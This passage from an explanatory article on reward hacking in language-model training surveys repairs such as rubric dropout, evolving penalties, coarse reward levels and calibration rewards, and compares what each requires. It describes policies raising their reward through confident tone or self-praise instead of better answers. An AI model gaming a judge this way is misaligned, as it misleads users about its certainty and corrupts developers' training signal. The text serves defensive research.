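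Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the largest policy peaked near step 200, then lost 21.5 points by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Without dropout, stopping near the peak would have left the policy at about 67 points, well above the late average with dropout. But a developer would need a stronger judge or another warning sign to know when to stop. Dropping too many criteria also lowers scores. With 60% dropped, the largest policy's medical score fell to 27.7, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

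The method can also fail when criteria are similar. If three criteria all reward clear organization and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together, so all three would disappear half the time. Dropping groups scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria separately, but the 2.8-point gain was measured against the weaker of the two repeated medical runs.

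Rubric dropout can't correct a bias that affects the judge's verdict on every criterion. If a confident tone makes the judge more likely to accept any claim, the policy earns more reward for that tone whichever criteria are dropped.

Another approach is to add new penalties during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model compares higher- and lower-scored answers from recent training steps. It looks for flaws that only the higher-scored answers share and writes each one as a rule that a judge can check on a single answer. This could catch self-praise while it is still spreading. It would work less well once every answer in a group sounds equally confident, because the higher-scored answers would no longer differ from the lower-scored ones in that way.

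### Grouping scores into coarse levels

A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, even when they are equally good. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models*. In one example, the question asked for the name of someone who won at Wimbledon in 2019, and a Skywork reward model scored several correct answers. Novak Djokovic scored −1.3, while Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, scored −19.3. Farah's score was lower than the −18.8 for Jack Sock, an incorrect answer, since he won nothing there that year.

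One method groups answers with similar scores and gives every answer in a group the same reward. It decides which scores count as similar by using Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off. The spread of the resulting scores measures the model's uncertainty, which the method uses to form the groups. The method needs no training or labels.

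The earlier example of raters who can check 60% of pairs shows how this could remove a bonus for confidence. That judge gave 1.47 points for correctness and 0.52 for assurance. Suppose the grouping sets a boundary at 1 point:

| Answer | Original score | Coarse score |
|---|---|---|
| Right and assured | 1.99 | 1 |
| Right and hedged | 1.47 | 1 |
| Wrong and assured | 0.52 | 0 |
| Wrong and hedged | 0 | 0 |

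A coarse score removes the bonus for confident presentation. This matters particularly with GRPO, which magnifies small score differences between otherwise equal answers. But a coarse score also doesn't reward hedging a wrong answer, so it doesn't train the policy to express doubt where it is warranted.

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that suitable boundaries can remove oversensitivity without losing any real differences in quality. The proof assumes that the judge's biases are less than half the gap between quality levels, so the judge already ranks every better answer above every worse one. The judge in the Everest example fails this condition. If raters can't check any of the pairs, the fitted judge gives 0.85 points to both assured answers and 0 to both hedged ones. Any boundary between those scores would separate the answers by tone alone.

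Monte Carlo dropout may not find the right boundaries either. It measures how much a score varies when parts of the network are switched off, and a judge could favor confident answers so consistently that the score hardly changes.

One experiment mixed a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant reward for style. A policy trained on the original scores overdid the style and got worse at the task, but one trained on coarse levels stayed good at it. Viswanathan and colleagues also ran more realistic training with several popular reward models. When they tested those policies on instruction-following and mathematics, coarse levels were never significantly worse than the original scores and often much better.

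A reward can also have too few levels. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a reward with only two values often gives every answer in a group the same score, so the policy learns nothing from that group. Finer scores avoid this but give the policy more ways to raise its reward without improving its answers.

### What each repair requires

| Repair | Known answers | Access to the judge | Extra computation |
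|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-M | None, but it needs preference labels | Developers must retrain it | One round of fine-tuning |
| PPO-C | None | Scores only | Almost none |
| Removing a direction | None to find the hedging direction, some to choose the strength | Developers must change its internal state | One pass over a small set of examples |
| RLCR | One for every training question | No judge needed | A short confidence analysis with each answer |
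| Calibrated decision rewards | About 1,000 labeled answers before training, and about 100 for a new kind of task | Probabilities from a specially trained layer | Two passes of a large judge per answer, or 43% of each step's time in the main experiment |
| Rubric dropout | None | A verdict on each criterion | None |
| Coarse levels | None | Developers must run it with parts switched off | Several passes per answer |

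A developer who uses a judge through a company's online service usually can't retrain it or change its internal state. They can still use PPO-C, rubric dropout, and changes that take little compute, such as Su's shorter grading prompt. Debate training and ensembles can also work through the service, but they require running more models.

If you have full access to the judge, removing the hedging direction is the most direct way to reduce the judge's bias toward unhedged wording. PPO-M and PPO-C act only on numerical ratings, and the other methods weren't designed to change how a judge treats hedges.

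A developer who has known answers for only some tasks could use RLCR on those tasks and hope that accurate confidence carries over to the rest. Damani and colleagues found some support for this on other tests, where RLCR left less than half the calibration error that training on correctness alone did. But those tests also had definite answers, so accurate confidence may not carry over as well to advice or open-ended research.
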